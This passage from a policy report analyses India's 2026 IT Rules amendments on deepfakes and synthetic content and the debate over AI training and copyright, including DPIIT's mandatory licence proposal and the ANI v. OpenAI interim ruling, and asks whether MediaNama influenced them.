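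Far fewer deepfakes appeared in 2024 than many had expected. One detection specialist told Karen Rebelo, in an article for BOOM, that his side had expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes but processed about 800 in three months. Campaigns still used a lot of AI. *Democracy vs Deepfakes* (DiResta, 2026) cites reports of more than 50 million AI-generated voice calls in two months, and of parties recreating dead politicians to support their successors. Some of this was ordinary outreach, which a complete ban might have stopped along with the frauds.

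### The draft of October 2025 and the final rules

MeitY published draft amendments to the IT Rules on 22 October 2025 and notified the final version on 10 February 2026, with effect from 20 February. Both versions deal with "synthetically generated information", the legal term for AI-made or AI-altered content that looks real. An article on the magazine site Magzter summarised the draft's main duties as labels, metadata, declarations by users and checks by platforms. *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Nishith Desai Associates, describes how the final version treats these duties.

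| Duty | Draft | Final rules |
|---|---|---|
| Visible or audible label | A tenth of the screen, or the first tenth of an audio clip | Prominent, with no fixed size |
| Metadata showing origin | Permanent and unique to the file | Permanent, where technically feasible |
| User's declaration that content is synthetic | Large social networks must ask for it | Kept |
| Verification of the declaration | Large social networks must use technical tools | Kept, with "reasonable and proportionate" measures |
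| Removal after a court or government order | No change from 36 hours | Three hours |

MeitY therefore kept all four of the draft's main duties in some form but dropped the fixed label size. It narrowed the definition by leaving out plain text and routine edits such as colour correction, but widened the range of services covered. The draft's duties for tools that create synthetic content now also apply to services that let users publish or share it, which could include messaging apps and cloud storage.

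The much shorter removal deadline first appeared in the final version, so nobody could comment on it during the consultation. The government told Parliament in August that platforms also have two hours, instead of 24, to act on a victim's complaint in sensitive cases such as nudity or impersonation (Prokerala, *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*, 2026).

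### How the rules would handle a fake

Suppose that two days before a vote, someone clones a candidate's voice with a free program on a laptop, adds some music and uploads the clip to a large social network. The program adds no metadata. When the network asks whether the clip is synthetic, the uploader says no. The network has to check, so it looks for metadata, finds none and runs a detector. The music causes the detector to miss the cloned voice, so the network publishes the clip without a label.

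Labels and metadata do little here because both depend on a cooperative toolmaker or an honest uploader. They work better on ordinary AI content. If a commercial image generator embeds metadata and the network preserves it while re-encoding, as the ban on removing such markers seems to require, the network can label the image without guessing. This avoids Koorma's problem for people who are not trying to hide anything.

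The candidate's best hope is to report the clip as an impersonation. The network then has two hours to act and can no longer easily say that it didn't know. Victims could already complain under the old rules, so the main improvement is speed, which matters two days before a vote. The rules also allow the uploader's identity to be disclosed to the victim. This partly answers Pahwa's point about perpetrators, though Singh would presumably ask who would prosecute them.

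Under the final rules, a large network fails in its due diligence if it knowingly allowed unlabelled or prohibited synthetic content, or failed to act on it. Whether the network keeps safe harbour for the hours before the complaint therefore depends on the meaning of "knowingly". Together with the phrase "reasonable and proportionate", this test is quite close to the best-efforts standard that Pahwa wanted and Chandrasekhar rejected in January 2024. But Nishith Desai Associates point out that the rules define no threshold for knowledge and do not settle whether a platform could lose its protection by innocently failing to detect a fake.

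Other parts of the rules encourage platforms to remove content. Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies IT (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules* (2026) notes that MeitY replaced a duty to "endeavour to deploy" technical measures with a duty to deploy them. A platform also keeps its safe harbour when it removes content under the rules, even if an automated classifier made the decision. LiveLaw's *Deepfakes Due Diligence* praises this clause because it means that a detector a platform builds will not be used against the platform in court. The clause also strengthens platforms' existing incentive to remove a clip when in doubt. A writer for the NALSAR Tech Law Forum fears that the rules will turn platforms into a de facto "speech police".

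The threat of losing safe harbour may be weaker in practice. A parliamentary panel found that no platform had ever lost it, even after late takedowns, according to a headline on ThePrint's *Deepfakes* page in April 2026. Nobody has yet tested Pahwa's claim that platforms could not survive the liability.

### Did MediaNama influence any of this?

MediaNama published the articles *Top Five Concerns with MeitY's Draft Synthetic Information Rules* (Pandey, 2025) a day after the draft's release and *Policy Brief* (Rajeev, 2025) five days later. It is unclear whether MediaNama also held a #NAMA discussion of the draft or the final rules.

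The 2024 report resembles the final rules in places, most obviously in its call for AI companies to make their output detectable, but that idea was already public. Pahwa had discussed a proposal for mandatory watermarks two weeks before the event, and according to ThePrint, Chandrasekhar had said in December 2023 that amended IT Rules were "actively under consideration".

Several other groups took part in the consultation or the debate around it. WITNESS (2025), a human-rights organisation that works with video, argued in its comments on the draft that the rules concentrated on removal and on platforms while neglecting the role of AI developers. Participants at a closed-door roundtable held by The Dialogue, a think tank in New Delhi, objected to "blanket labelling", according to The Tribune's *Stakeholders flag concerns over blanket labelling in draft IT rules* (2025). Nishith Desai Associates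 also made a submission, and says that several of its suggestions, and those of others, appear to have been included in the final rules. There is no comparable evidence linking a #NAMA discussion to the final rules.

The Election Commission's order also has more likely explanations. According to BOOM, it came a week after a delegation from the ruling BJP, led by Ashwini Vaishnaw, asked for urgent measures on deepfakes. The digital-rights group SFLC.in had also written to the Commission after holding its own expert discussion in March (*Joint letter to ECI on generative AI and manipulated media content*, 2024). MediaNama's report also made recommendations to the Commission, but a visit from the governing party in the middle of an election probably had more influence.

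## Copyright and the training of AI models

It is unclear whether MediaNama has held a #NAMA discussion on copyright and AI training, or whether Pahwa has published a view on the subject under his own name. MediaNama has, however, reported on other people's views. *Is India's Copyright Act Ready for AI-Related Challenges?* (Parasnis, 2025) covered an event that the government's Copyright Office held in New Delhi in June 2025. MediaNama's *DPIIT Royalties Plan Risk Excluding Copyright of Original Creators* covered a discussion that SFLC.in organised at IIIT Hyderabad, a technology institute, on 31 January 2026. The discussion followed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids reporters to say who said what.

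MediaNama also has a direct interest in the outcome because it is a publisher, and developers can train AI models on its articles. However, its sponsors have included Google, Microsoft and Meta, which build these models and would rather not pay for training data.

### Does training infringe copyright?

Suppose a small news site has 20,000 articles that anyone can read for free. A developer's crawler downloads them to a server. The developer cleans the text, converts it to another format, moves it to faster storage and feeds it in batches to a model, which adjusts its weights (internal numbers) to predict the text better. By then the developer has copied every article several times.

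Section 14 of the Copyright Act gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it, which includes storing it. On a plain reading, a developer infringes as soon as it downloads a protected work for training. Developers reply that copyright protects a work's expression, not its facts or ideas, and that a model only learns statistical patterns. This argument defends the finished model better than the copies stored to train it, and it is weaker when a model memorises its training data. In late 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them.

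If the copies do infringe, the developer needs an exception. American law has "fair use", under which a court weighs four factors, including the effect on the market for the work, and can excuse almost any kind of use. Indian law has a narrower exception, "fair dealing", which Section 52(1)(a) limits to private or personal use, including research; criticism or review; and reporting current events. A developer has to show that training serves one of these purposes before a court considers whether it is fair. Even research, the most obvious of these, is hard to apply to a company building a product for millions of customers, because the Act mentions it as part of "private or personal use".

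The Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade (DPIIT), which handles copyright policy, appointed a committee on AI and copyright in April 2025. In DPIIT's working paper *One Nation One License One Payment* (2025), the committee declined to say whether training infringes copyright or whether fair dealing excuses it. It noted that the Delhi High Court's rulings conflict, since some treat the American fair use factors only as a supplement to section 52 of the Copyright Act and others use "fair dealing" and "fair use" interchangeably.

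Even the American fair use test has not produced consistent answers. In 2025 one judge of a Californian court found for Meta and another for Anthropic, but they disagreed about how training affects the market for books. Another American court rejected the fair use defence of ROSS, a company that had used a rival's summaries of legal cases to train a competing research tool.

### Who wants what

Rightsholders want developers to ask permission and pay. Everyone the committee consulted from the content industry supported voluntary licensing, which lets an owner refuse or set a price. The Digital News Publishers Association (DNPA), which represents the digital arms of established media companies, told the committee that training on its members' work without consent was infringement, according to Inc42's *News Publishers Flag Use Of Copyrighted Materials By AI Giants Without Consent*.

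Most of the technology companies consulted wanted a copyright exception allowing text and data mining, the computer analysis of large collections of works, without payment. A smaller group wanted owners to be able to opt out. Nasscom, the technology industry's association, had members on the committee and dissented. It wanted developers to be allowed to train on anything they could lawfully access, even for profit, unless the owner had opted out. Owners would do this through a notice that crawlers can read on open websites, or through the terms of access for paywalled works.

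A majority of the committee rejected both approaches and recommended a mandatory licence, under which developers could train on copyrighted works without permission but would have to pay, and owners could not refuse.

Voluntary licensing would probably be of limited value to the small news site. exchange4media's *OpenAI vs ANI* notes that AI companies have signed deals with selected news organisations. Few developers would bother negotiating over 20,000 articles, however, so the site would probably get no offers and its right to refuse them would be of little use. Opting out would be easy, but the site could hardly check whether developers complied. The committee made much the same argument, adding that small creators may not know they can opt out and that an opt-out is lost once someone copies a text and removes its metadata.

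### How the mandatory licence would work

Any developer of generative AI could train on any work it had lawfully accessed. In return, it would pay a percentage of the revenue from the resulting systems. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, which courts could review. The money would go to a single non-profit body, the Copyright Royalties Collective for AI Training, whose members would be rightsholders' organisations, one for each class of work. Those organisations would distribute the money to their members and to non-members who had registered their works.

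According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, DPIIT's additional secretary, Himani Pande, told reporters that the collective would seek payment only once a company had commercialised its model. A start-up could therefore train its model without paying upfront, and would pay only if it later earned money.

As an invented example, suppose developers earn 50 billion rupees from the systems covered and the rate is 1%, so they owe 500 million rupees. Half goes to written works, and owners have registered 50 million of them. If every work earns the same, each gets 5 rupees, and the news site gets 100,000 rupees a year (roughly $1,000) for its 20,000 works, before the collective's costs. That might pay a reporter for a month or two. A higher rate would help, but so many people own written work that each share would probably stay small. A speaker at the Hyderabad discussion feared that royalties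 might come to "Rs 2 per person".

The committee gave two main reasons for not letting owners refuse. Negotiating with each of them would be slow and expensive, particularly for start-ups. And if many owners withheld their work, models would be trained on narrower data and become less accurate and more biased. The second reason holds for owners as a group but is weak for any one of them, since no model would get noticeably worse without this site's articles. The site could presumably still put them behind a paywall, because the licence covers only works that are lawfully accessed, but it would lose readers.

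### Objections to the licence

Publishers and film companies objected mainly to losing control. At a roundtable in spring 2026 chaired by Sanjeev Sanyal, an economic adviser to the prime minister, a delegation from the creative industries asked for DPIIT's proposal to be withdrawn, according to Film Information's *Creative Industries Unite to Defend Copyright in AI Age* (2026). SFLC.in's *Understanding Trust and Safety in AI* reports that speakers at its own roundtable on DPIIT's paper called the proposed model paternalistic and said it legitimised "data theft".

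Others doubted that the money would reach the people who made the works. *Policy Advisory* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, cites a labour welfare fund holding 52 billion rupees as an example of money collected but never paid out. It also objects that a single mandatory collective would prevent competing pools from forming and bargaining for better terms. That point is sound, though the paper's description of the collective as a monopsony, or sole buyer, is debatable because the government would fix the price.

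The problem is worse for folk artists, whom the committee especially wanted to protect. It cited an estimate that India's informal music industry employs over 14 million people, and noted that families pass down much of this work orally. Yet an artist would have to register a work to be paid for it, and a song of unknown age may have no copyright owner. According to MediaNama's report on the Hyderabad discussion, someone who photographs another person's art may also hold a separate copyright in the photograph. The royalty might then go to the photographer.

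Developers would be paying for something they believe should be free. Agrawal (2026), in *A Doctrinal Critique of the DPIIT Working Paper on Generative AI*, argued that the committee had built a remedy without first showing a legal wrong. This is a fair description of the working paper, but it does not defeat the proposal, because Parliament can create a new right to payment without finding that anyone broke the old law. The case for the licence therefore has to rest on economics. The committee argued that people would create less if developers never paid them, and that models would end up training on the output of other models. Payments of 5 rupees an article would do little to prevent that.

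### ANI v. OpenAI

The news agency ANI sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court in 2024 for using its reports to train ChatGPT. According to CMS's *ANI Media Pvt Ltd v. OpenAI OpCo LLC*, the DNPA and associations of music companies and book publishers intervened for ANI, while the Broadband India Forum and two other groups supported OpenAI. Mukherjee (2025) reported in *On the Pen Losing Its Might* that the DNPA's lawyer argued unrestrained training would lead to the decline of digital news.

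On 24 July 2026, after 32 hearings, Justice Amit Bansal refused to grant ANI an interim injunction, which would have restrained OpenAI until the case ended. Hindustan Times' *Delhi HC's OpenAI-ANI ruling* (2026) lists three questions on which he ruled: whether training is fair dealing, whether ChatGPT's answers infringe, and whether Indian courts can hear the case.

On training, he held that OpenAI's use of ANI's reports was prima facie fair dealing (that is, it appeared so before a full trial) under the clause covering private use and research. *From CCH to ChatGPT* (Geist, 2026) says Canadian law played the key role in this finding. In *CCH* (2004), Canada's Supreme Court had read "research" broadly enough to include the work of lawyers practising for profit, and a commercial developer needs a similarly broad reading. But the Canadian statute lists research as a separate purpose, while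 the Indian one places it under "private or personal use". That difference seems important and is probably the weakest point in the reasoning.

ANI also failed to show that ChatGPT's answers infringed. Hussain (2026) explained in *When Journalism Became ANI's Weakness Against OpenAI* that the court accepted that copyright protects the wording of news reports but held that anyone may use the facts in them. This is standard copyright law, but it is hard on news publishers. If a small site spends three months uncovering a scandal, the facts are the valuable part of its report, and a chatbot can repeat them in different words the same day.

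On the third question, the judge rejected OpenAI's argument that Indian courts had no jurisdiction because it trained its models and kept its servers abroad, according to Chambers' *Delhi High Court's ANI v OpenAI Shaping AI Copyright Law in India*.

A court deciding on an injunction also compares the harm to each side and asks whether money could make up for the claimant's losses. The judge thought an injunction could slow the development of Indian language models and hurt millions of ChatGPT users. He treated ANI's offer to sell OpenAI a licence for $7.5 million partly as evidence that money could compensate ANI. Trying to sell a licence therefore weakens a publisher's case for an injunction.

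Aparajita Lath, an intellectual property lawyer, objected to considering AI's benefits to society when deciding whether a particular use of a work is fair, because those benefits are a separate and broader question of public policy. She is surely right that the two questions differ, since power stations also benefit society but still pay for coal.

### What the order changes

For now the order favours developers. It lets them train without permission or payment, and apparently without even the opt-out that Nasscom was willing to accept. Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users* that the court differed with DPIIT's paper, and that the judge thought developing language models would not be economically viable if developers needed licences from many sources. However, the judge's concern is mainly an argument against voluntary licensing, because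 the committee proposed a single payment largely to spare developers from negotiating many licences.

The order still gives developers more reason to oppose the mandatory licence. While the law was uncertain, the licence would have protected them from lawsuits. If training is already legal, they would be paying for something they can do for free. In the spring, publishers wanted the licence withdrawn, but it may now be the best deal they can get.

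All this could change on ANI's appeal. On 15 September 2026 the court issued notice, a formal request for OpenAI's response, according to *Delhi High Court Issues Notice On ANI's Appeal* (Thapliyal, 2026). *No news content for AI-training without licences* (Hindustan Times, 2026), an opinion piece, warned developers against misreading an interim order as permission to ignore copyright. DPIIT's committee had already noted that interim rulings set no precedent and that other High Courts need not follow Delhi's.

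ANI argues that Indian law provides for fair dealing, not fair use, according to Business Standard's *Delhi High Court seeks OpenAI reply on ANI challenge to copyright ruling* (2026). The text of section 52 supports this. But the rulings that treated the two terms as interchangeable came from Division Benches of the same court, which outrank a single judge, so ANI may have to persuade the appeal judges to read those rulings narrowly.

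DPIIT does not appear to have settled its final position. Its committee had promised a second paper by February 2026, on who owns AI-generated works and who is liable when they infringe. According to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026), the paper was still not ready on 4 October and the committee had gone quiet. According to the news report on LexisNexis, the government would probably amend the Copyright Act after that paper, so the delay may also hold up the licence.

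Little suggests that MediaNama influenced any of this. The working paper's chapters on existing law cite court rulings, foreign scholars and the US Copyright Office, but not MediaNama. It is unclear whether the court's order mentions MediaNama. The timing also makes influence on the working paper unlikely. *'Fair Dealing' Fix in Copyright Law Will Not Reduce Legal Exposure* (Singh, 2025) described the committee's conclusions after it had reached them, and the report from Hyderabad came even later. Parasnis's article appeared before the paper, but it covered an event that the government itself had organised.
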